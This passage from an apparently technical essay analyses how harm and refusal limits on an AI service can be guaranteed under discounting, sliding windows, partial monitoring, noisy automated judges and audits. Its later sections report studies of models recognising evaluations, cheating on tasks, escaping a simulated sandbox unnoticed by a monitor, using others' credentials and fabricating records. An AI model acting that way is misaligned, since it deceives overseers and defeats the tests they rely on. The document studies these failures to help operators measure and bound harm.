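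When β is at most 1/3, three modes are enough for the best equal guarantee in the screening example. The system refuses the first request with probability 0.5. If that request was harmful, it refuses everything afterwards, and if it was harmless, it answers everything. After a harmful first request, the expected discounted harm is (1 − β)/2, and the refusals weigh at most β, which is no larger than the harm. The other case is symmetric. No strategy can do better, because one of the two first-round bounds is always at least 0.5, so the best guarantee is exactly (1 − β)/2. Although it would be absurd for a real service, this policy is optimal when the first request outweighs all the later ones by at least two to one.

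For larger β the system has to keep adjusting. At β = 0.5, a few applications of Φ, starting once from the frontier of fixed policies and once from the undiscounted frontier, put the best equal guarantee between 0.298 and 0.307. For β close to 1, we can adapt the rule that refuses with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂) by discounting each update of the weights. The bound on each loss is then

0.25 + 0.79 · √((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

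| Discount factor β | Best equal guarantee on the discounted average |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the first round counts) | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | About 0.30 |
| 0.999 | Between 0.25 and 0.27 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaches 0.25 |

Discounting never lowers the guarantee below 0.25, because it does not help the system against an opponent who tosses a fair coin for each request. For an impatient operator, the lowest discounted limit the system can guarantee on both losses is slightly above 0.25, even though it can meet a limit of 0.25 on the plain average.

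### Computing the frontier with linear programmes

The long-run frontier is usually a curve with no simple formula, so Kamble and colleagues approximate it by one with finitely many corners. For two losses, they scale the discounted totals to lie between 0 and 1 and draw 2N + 1 parallel lines, each with a fixed difference between the two bounds. On each line, they solve a linear programme, with the action probabilities and continuation points as variables, to find the lowest point that Φ can reach from the current frontier. They then join these points to form the next approximate frontier and repeat the procedure.

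Each approximation adds an error of at most 1/N, and later applications of Φ shrink it. After n repetitions, the distance from the true frontier is at most

(1/N) · (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β) + βⁿ.

The second term soon becomes negligible, but the first is harder to reduce when β is close to 1. With β = 0.99, reducing the error to 0.01 requires N = 10,000, which means 20,001 lines.

The solved programmes also give a strategy with one mode per line. If a continuation point lies between two corners, the system picks one of the corresponding modes at random, with probabilities that give the right average. The strategy is a finite automaton computed entirely before deployment, so in use the system only looks up its refusal probability and its next mode.

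The table grows very quickly as the number of losses increases. With K losses, the number of modes is K(N + 1)^(K−1) − (K − 1). For N = 20, that is 41 modes for two losses, 1,321 for three, and about 8 trillion for ten. An operator with separate limits for many categories of harm would need a different approximation.

### The experiment with two experts

Kamble and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a single loss. In each round, a system follows one of two experts, exactly one of whom is right, and loses 1 if it follows the wrong one. The test used Blackwell's vector of regrets, which has one entry for each expert.

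The computed frontiers show that the best achievable discounted regret is at most about 0.689 for β = 0.8 and 0.934 for β = 0.9. The standard bounds for Hedge, adapted to discounted losses, are about 0.98 and 1.35. Hedge's actual regret could have been lower than its bounds, so they simulated 10,000 runs of 100 rounds against each of three opponents:

- An opponent who chose the wrong expert at random caused similar regret for all the methods.
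- Against the other two, one of whom made one expert better on average, the new strategies had much lower regret than Hedge. They also beat an algorithm that is optimal for a related game with a random end.
- At β = 0.8, one opponent pushed Hedge well above 0.689, which proves that Hedge is not optimal there. At β = 0.9, Hedge came close to the bound of 0.934.

The strategies had 203 modes at β = 0.8 and 403 at β = 0.9. Much smaller versions, with 21 and 41 modes, did about equally well, which the theory does not explain. The proven error bound for a strategy contains a term of order 1/(N(1 − β)²), which is larger than the corresponding term for the frontier. On the scale from 0 to 1, the bound is about 0.55 for the strategy with 203 modes and above 1 for the other three, so it guarantees nothing for them. The simulated opponents were not proven worst cases, which could partly explain the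 good results.

Kamble and colleagues solved the expert problem exactly for β = 0.5. To keep its regret against both experts equally low, the system picks an expert at random in the first round, then always follows whichever expert was right in that round. The first round weighs as much as all later rounds combined, so later results give no reason to switch.

The paper does not extend the method to long-run averages, which it describes as less straightforward. The convergence proof requires β to be below 1.

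### When tomorrow's plan contradicts today's

In a known environment without limits, a policy that is optimal today stays optimal tomorrow. With limits, it can stop being optimal even if nothing unexpected happens.

In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the discount factor β determines whether the limit has any effect. Moving from left to right gives +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second, whose expected total must not fall below 0. Each round spent on the right gives +1 on both. If 75% of runs start on the left and only the first step counts (β = 0), the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* works out the case β = 0.25, where this probability falls to 0.4 because later gains on the right partly offset the initial −1. From β = 0.5 upwards, they offset it fully,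 so the system can always move right immediately.

Now suppose β = 0.25 and a run is still on the left after one round. If the operator solves the problem again with the left as the certain starting point, staying there forever is the only way to meet the limit. The original plan would have kept moving right with probability 0.6 per round, because runs that started on the right would balance the average. Solving again after the first round reduces the expected main reward from 1 to about 0.93.

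In other cases, replanning breaks the limit. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) introduced an example about long-run averages, which *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* restates with its numbers. The expected share of time in bad states may be at most 0.125. Half the runs enter a part of the system where the share is 0.2 and there are no choices to make. The other half reach a state with two options, one earning $10 per step and the other $20. The $20 option has a share of 0.1, so a plan that starts from that state can take it. But the expected share over all runs would then be (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, which is over the limit, so a plan made at the beginning has to take the $10 option.

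There are several ways to make the plans agree, each with a drawback:

- *Carry the remaining allowance forward.* The unlucky half of the runs uses up so much of the limit that the other half may have a share of only 0.05. With this stricter limit, replanning gives the same answer as the original plan. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) uses a similar "risk-to-go" to resolve Haviv's example. However, what the system may do then depends on runs that can no longer happen.
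- *Apply the limit to every run.* Haviv recommends this, and it does remove the inconsistency. In the example, though, half the runs have a share of 0.2 whatever the system does, so no policy is acceptable.
- *Limit only what the decision can affect.* *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* prefers this solution, which allows the $20 option. The overall share is then 0.15, so an operator bound by a regulator's overall limit of 0.125 could not use it.

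An allowance carried forward can also become far too large. Suppose the limit is 0.3, and 99% of runs have a share of 0.2. The remaining 1% could have a share of up to 0.3 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.2 without breaking the overall limit. Since no share can exceed 1, those runs effectively have no limit. The paper illustrates this with a lottery winner who may squander everything because winning was so unlikely. A rare group of users could be left unprotected in the same way.

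Feinstein and colleagues give a related example with two starting states. Each has a cost vector that can be achieved from it, but no single policy that uses only the current state and the date achieves both. One requires always taking the left action, and the other always taking the right. Once runs from both starts can reach the same state, the system has to keep a record of where it began.

### Different discount factors for different harms

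An operator might want to discount some harms faster than others, since a wrongful refusal may be forgotten in a week while leaked personal data can cause trouble for years. The proof that stationary policies are enough does not cover this case, because it assumes a single discount factor.

In the screening example, let q = 0.4, with a harm limit of 0.25 and discount factors of 0.9 for harm and 0.5 for refusals. The best stationary policy still refuses with probability 0.375, and its discounted refusal rate is 0.225. A policy that uses the date can postpone refusals until they count for almost nothing. It answers the first nine requests, refuses the tenth with probability 0.68 and refuses everything after that. Its discounted harm is also 0.25, but its discounted refusal rate is only about 0.001.

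Feinberg and Shwartz (1995), in *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards*, prove that if any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy eventually becomes stationary and stops randomising. Before then it may depend on the date and randomise, but the number of extra actions that randomising requires, counted over all dates and states, is at most the number of limits. The policy above has this form, with one randomisation for one limit.

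Finding such a policy can be difficult. With a common discount factor, a linear programme can determine whether the limits can be met. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's result that this question is NP-hard when the discount factors differ and there are m states and 2m − 1 limits. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for the simplest case, minimising one discounted cost under a limit on another.

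The example also shows that a discounted objective can hide frequent refusals. The optimal policy refuses every harmless request from the eleventh onwards, so its refusal rate in ordinary use is 0.6, but the discounted figure is only 0.001.

### What a discounted limit permits late in deployment

The same problem affects harm under a single discount factor. With β = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the system could refuse the first four requests, refuse the fifth with probability 0.47 and answer all later ones. Its expected discounted harm would be 0.25, the same as if it refused each request with probability 0.375, but its harm rate would be 0.4 from the sixth request on.

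With a worse mix of requests, a system can meet the limit without preventing any of the late harm. For β = 0.99, all requests after the 138th together weigh less than 0.25, so a system that has done no harm by then can answer every harmful request from then on and still meet the limit. Raising β to 0.9999 moves this point to request 13,863, which a service with a million requests a day reaches in about 20 minutes.

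A *sliding-window* limit avoids this by applying to every stretch of a given length, such as any 1,000 consecutive requests. The table compares it with the other ways of counting at a harm limit of 0.25.

| How the limit counts losses | After a long clean start | After a burst of harm at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the whole run | Harm may continue until it makes up 25% of the run | Later good behaviour averages it away |
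| Discounted from launch, β = 0.99 | After 138 clean requests, harm may continue for ever | 29 harmful answers in a row break the limit permanently |
| Every window of 1,000 requests | At most 250 harmful answers in any window | More than 250 break the limit, but later windows can still meet it |

A fixed budget is stricter still. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires that the total cost so far never exceed a budget, with certainty. Keeping costs low early leaves more of the budget for later, but the system can't regain any budget it has used.

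An error rate is harder to guarantee over every window than over the system's lifetime, because low error rates outside a window cannot offset high ones inside it. In the screening example, the system can restart its weights every 300 requests. A window of 10,000 requests then includes the start of at most 34 blocks, each with an expected excess of at most about 14 errors over the target. The window may also include the end of an earlier block, which can add up to about 225. With a target of 0.25, the expected rate of each error in any such window is therefore at most about 0.32, however long the system has been running. For windows of a million requests, blocks of 6,500 reduce this bound to about 0.265. With the methods from Lee and colleagues whose bounds hold over every stretch of time, the operator does not have to choose a block size.

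## What can be guaranteed when some harms are not observed

Blackwell's algorithm, and the weight rule that restarts every 300 requests, both need to know which decisions were errors. A real operator often doesn't. A user whose harmless request meets a refusal may simply leave, and the error never enters the count. Missing information of this kind takes four forms:

- *Losses seen only after some actions.* Answering a request may reveal that it was harmful, while refusing it reveals nothing.
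- *Late losses.* The label arrives after the system has made many more decisions, as when a fraud comes to light weeks later.
- *Noisy or biased readings.* An automated judge labels the replies and makes mistakes.
- *Losses that nobody ever sees.* Someone follows bad medical advice and never reports the result.

### The condition for approachability with partial monitoring

Game theorists call the general problem *partial monitoring*. After each round, the system receives a signal instead of the loss vector, and the signal's probabilities depend on what both sides did. Under Blackwell's reply condition, the system can choose a separate reply to each opponent mixture. Under partial monitoring, if two mixtures produce signals with the same probabilities, the system needs one reply that works against both.

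Write H(q) for the signal pattern of an opponent mixture q. It lists the probabilities of the signals for every action the system could take, including actions it rarely takes. A closed convex target is approachable exactly when, for every q, the system has a mixture p such that

the expected losses of p against q′ lie in the target for every q′ with H(q′) = H(q).

Vianney Perchet proved this characterisation, as *On an unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals* notes. The condition is necessary because the system behaves identically against all opponents with the same signal pattern. If no single mixture is acceptable against all of them, the system's long-run behaviour fails against at least one, which the opponent can choose. *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (2013) gives a version in terms of half-spaces, like Blackwell's.

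*Robust approachability and regret minimization in games with partial monitoring* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2011) illustrates the condition with a game of matching pennies in the dark. The opponent chooses between two columns that give the system the same signal. The system has two actions. One scores 1 in the first column and −1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. An uneven mixture of the actions could lose on average undetected, so only an even mixture guarantees an average of 0.

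### Which limits survive in the screening example

Suppose the system learns whether a request was harmful only if it answers the request. Researchers call this the *apple tasting* problem, because you learn whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. The signal pattern includes what answering would reveal, so only one share q of harmful requests fits each pattern, and the condition reduces to Blackwell's. The system can still keep both averages at 0.25.

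If neither action reveals anything, the system has no feedback to adapt to, and every q is consistent with the one possible pattern of observations. The refusal probability must therefore be acceptable for every mix of requests. This is the same condition as for a fixed policy, c₁ + c₂ ≥ 1, so the best equal guarantee is again 0.5.

Many real cases fall between these two. Suppose that some harmful requests look harmless even after an answer, and that each request has a chance of at most s of being one of them. Let v be the share of requests that turn out to be visibly harmful. The true harm could be as high as (v + s)(1 − p), and the true rate of wrongful refusals as high as p(1 − v). These bounds are equal at p = (v + s)/(1 + s), where both are (v + s)(1 − v)/(1 + s). The opponent does most damage with v = (1 − s)/2, so the best equal guarantee is

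(1 + s)/4.

| Largest share of hidden harm, s | Best equal guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

The guarantee therefore weakens only slightly if the share s of undetectable requests is small and the operator knows how small it is. If an attacker can send as many undetectable requests as they like, s is 1 and the labels provide no guarantee in the worst case.

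### How the algorithm explores, and how slowly it converges

Perchet's original method needed an amount of computation per step that grew exponentially with the number of past steps. Mannor and colleagues give a strategy whose cost per step stays constant, for a class of games that includes the screening example:

1. Divide the run into blocks of L rounds and use one mixture throughout each block.
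2. In each round, with probability γ, ignore the mixture and choose an action uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the block, estimate the signal pattern. Each observation counts as 1 divided by the probability of the action that produced it.
4. Replace the estimate by the nearest possible pattern and work out the set of losses consistent with it. An ordinary approachability algorithm then treats that whole set as the outcome and supplies the next mixture.

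The weighting in step 3 corrects for the requests that the system refused. If the system answers each request in a block of 1,000 with probability 0.2 and finds 80 harmful ones, each of those 80 counts five times, so the estimate is 400 harmful requests, or 40%.

With blocks of L ≈ T^(3/5) rounds and a random action in a fraction γ = T^(−1/5) of rounds, the distance to the target after T rounds is of order T^(−1/5), apart from logarithms. For 100,000 requests, that means 100 blocks of 1,000, with a random action in 10% of rounds. Halving the distance takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when the system sees every loss. *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring. Calibration-Based Optimal Algorithms* (2011) achieves the best possible rate for the related problem of regret, T^(−1/3) per round, which is faster than T^(−1/5) but slower than the T^(−1/2) achieved with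 full information.

The screening system can reach T^(−1/3) too, with a small change to the weight rule. It always observes its harmful answers, but it has to estimate its wrongful refusals. It does this by adding p/(1 − p) to the count each time it answers a request that turns out to be harmless. At a refusal probability of p = 0.75, each such answer adds three wrongful refusals to the count. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy when p is close to 1, so the system must answer every request with probability at least ε. The forced answers add at most ε to the harm rate, and the estimation error is roughly 1/√(εT). Setting ε = T^(−1/3) balances the two. After a million requests, ε is 0.01 and each average is typically within about 0.02 of its limit, compared with 0.0008 if the system observed every label.

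Exploration matters most when the harm limit is strict. With limits of 0.25, the system often answers half of all requests anyway and learns enough from them. But if the harm limit is 0.01 and an opponent sends only harmful requests, forced answers to 1% of them use up the whole limit.

### When labels arrive late

A fixed delay in labels slows convergence but does not change which limits the system can keep on average, because every label arrives eventually. If labels arrive 99 requests late, the operator can run 100 copies of Blackwell's algorithm and assign requests to them in turn, so that each copy has all its own labels before it acts again. As with restarted blocks, the overall average is no further from the target than the mean of the copies' distances. After T requests, that distance is at most about 1.03·√(100/T), which is about 0.1 after 10,000 requests and 0.01 after a million.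 Reaching a given bound therefore takes 100 times as many requests as it would without the delay.

When delays are long, the guarantee is nearly useless. A service with a million requests a day and labels that take a week to arrive would need seven million copies, and would take about two years to bring the bound down to 0.1. Its operator can still make corrections in practice if conditions change slowly, but cannot rely on the theorem against an opponent.

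### What noise in the readings costs

Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, studies a system that receives only noisy measurements of its own constraint violations. In each round, an opponent chooses a convex loss and a convex constraint. The system receives estimates of the constraint's value and of both functions' slopes at its chosen action. The errors in these estimates must average zero and have bounded variance. Aggarwal compares the system with the best fixed action that satisfies every round's constraint.

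The algorithm, LEDGER, trims extreme readings and keeps a running balance of the observed excess, which it resets to zero when it becomes negative. It penalises the constraint by a factor that grows exponentially with the balance. Its expected regret is of order √T. Its *budget violation*, the largest total excess over any stretch of consecutive rounds, is of order √(T log T). This measure suits an operator who worries about bursts, because slack from before a burst does not offset the excess during it. The logarithm is due to the noise, and no algorithm with regret of order √T can avoid it when the errors are Gaussian and of fixed size.

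The guarantees are far weaker if safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones. Aggarwal compares two situations in which the system must choose the largest number x it can without exceeding a limit. In the first, the limit is always 0.5 and each reading is off by θ, upwards or downwards at random. In the second, the readings are exact but the limit jumps at random between 0.5 − θ and 0.5 + θ. Choosing 0.5 is ideal in the first situation but breaks the limit half the time in the second. Because the readings look the same in both, any algorithm has either regret or total violation of at least θT/3 over T rounds in at least one of them. With θ = 0.3, that is 100,000 over a million rounds. Knowing that the noise is Gaussian, and how large it is, improves this bound only by a logarithmic factor.

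Noise that averages out is a minor problem for limits on averages but a severe one for limits on each decision. The results do not cover bias. If every reading understates the harm by 0.02, the total error after a million requests is 20,000, and collecting more data does not reveal it.

### When the payoffs are hidden but the opponent's moves are not

Some systems can do well without seeing any payoff. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) studies two-player games whose state changes with both players' actions. One player's gain is the other's loss, and the game is symmetric, so swapping the players' roles and strategies swaps their payoffs. The learner doesn't know the payoffs or the transition probabilities, but it sees the states and the opponent's actions.

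The learner can keep its expected total payoff near zero by imitating the opponent in each state. If it plays a against b as often as it plays b against a, the payoffs cancel, whatever they are. Keeping these frequencies balanced is an approachability problem. Over T episodes of H steps, with n actions and S states, the learner's expected total payoff stays within order n√(TSH) of zero. Ablin and Cohen prove that no learner can improve on this order in general.

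The screening example lacks both of the features that make this possible. The system's choice to answer or refuse does not mirror the opponent's choice to send a harmful or harmless request, and the system cannot see which type of request the opponent sent. If it learned the type of each request, it could calculate both losses without observing either.

### How a judge's errors shift a measured harm rate

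Operators of language models usually get their labels from an automated judge, which is often another model. Let FN be the share of harmful replies that the judge passes and FP the share of harmless replies that it flags. Then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − FN) + (1 − true rate) × FP.

Solving for the true rate gives the correction

true rate = (measured rate − FP)/(1 − FN − FP).

Take a judge with FN = 30% and FP = 0.5%:

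| True harm rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|
| 6% | 4.67% |
| 1% | 1.20% |
| 0.1% | 0.57% |

The same judge understates high rates and overstates low ones, and the two errors cancel at a true rate of about 1.6%. A model with a true rate of 6% would pass if the operator applied a 5% limit directly to the measured rate. To keep the true rate at or below 5%, the operator has to require a measured rate of at most 3.98%, minus a margin for sampling error.

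The correction works well for loose limits but badly for strict ones. Suppose the operator estimates FP from 5,000 hand-labelled harmless replies, which gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If the measured rate is 0.57%, moving FP up or down by one standard error gives a corrected rate between 0 and 0.24%, so the operator cannot tell whether the model meets a limit of 0.1%.

FN and FP can also change when the system starts to use the judge. If a filter blocks everything the judge flags, it stops 70 out of 100 harmful replies and lets 30 through. The same judge would measure a harm rate of zero if it were run again on the replies that went out. Training against a learned cost model can have a similar effect by removing the harms the model detects and leaving the others. The operator therefore needs fresh human labels from the deployed system as well as the error rates from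 the judge's original test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor to count attempts by AI models to cheat in its evaluations. It checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and presented the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A lower bound can prove that a system has broken a limit, but proving that the system has stayed within it requires an upper bound, which in turn requires an upper bound on FN.

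### Tests that a model recognises

Even a perfect judge measures only the behaviour it observes. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave differently in the two.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. In another test, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos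 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

A model that recognises when it is being tested could meet a harm limit in tests but exceed it in deployment. Suppose a model recognises 96% of test cases and does no harm in them, but gives harmful replies in 25% of the rest. Its measured harm rate is 1%, but if it behaves in deployment as it does in the tests it fails to recognise, its true rate is 25%. In general, if a model recognises a fraction a of the tests and its measured harm rate is m, its true rate could be as high as m/(1 − a). This is a worst case, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may act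 the same way regardless.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single artificial task, but under a 10% limit, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the line and failed without it.

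OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 23% of real ones. What they thought the test measured mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling the models that they were being evaluated did not change their performance significantly, but naming the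 right objective raised it strongly and naming a wrong one lowered it strongly. The test cases matched the real sessions only approximately.

An operator cannot correct a test result by a standard factor, since even the direction of the error varies. Developers do not always publish enough information to determine that direction. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's system card connects awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but does not report how large the effect was or whether it made behaviour better or worse. The problem may also grow with training. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on.

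A model that behaves well only when it detects a test gives the same signal in those tests as a model that always behaves well, in the terms of partial monitoring. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, so a limit verified only in such tests is not guaranteed to hold outside them.

### Audits and worst-case bounds

Random audits of real use are the most direct remedy. If the operator picks the sample after the system has replied, the request cannot contain any sign of whether the reply will be audited. Audits of refused requests can also replace forced exploration, because a person can label a refused request without anyone answering it. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 20,000 of 100,000 requests and the operator audits a random 1% of its refusals. The audit will find about 200 errors, which gives an estimated wrongful refusal rate of about 20% of all requests, with a standard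 error of about 1.4 percentage points.

Rare harms require much larger audits. If 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, a 1% audit misses all of them more than a third of the time. When n audited replies include no harm, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so verifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires auditing 30,000 replies and finding no harm. If auditors miss 30% of harmful replies, the number rises to about 43,000. Audits also cannot find a harm that leaves no trace in the conversation.

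OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes similar weaknesses in the company's monitoring of real use. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors can miss them, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next. The company also has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and these agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. This search can find failures that a random sample would almost never include, but it does not give a harm rate because the cases are not chosen at random. OpenAI also replays real conversations with simulated tool responses. These replays look more natural than invented tests, though inconsistencies in the responses can still reveal that they are simulated.

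Waiting for real outcomes avoids some of a judge's errors, since a fraud report or a medical record may show harm that the conversation does not. This is a good way to check the judge's error rates, but it is too slow to reliably stop a sudden attack. The count of reported harms is also only a lower bound, because some victims never report.

An operator who cannot wait for labels can count every unlabeled answer as harmful. Suppose the harm limit is 0.25 and labels arrive 1,000 requests late. The system answers a request only if its confirmed harmful answers and its unlabeled answers together stay within 25% of the requests so far. The harm average then never exceeds the limit, whatever the opponent does. The system can answer only 250 of the first 1,000 requests, but if no harm turns up, it can answer everything from about the 4,000th request on. If the labels never arrive, it can only ever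 answer a quarter of requests, and it wrongly refuses the other 75% if all the answers would have been harmless. The partial-monitoring condition shows that no policy can guarantee a lower rate of wrong refusals.
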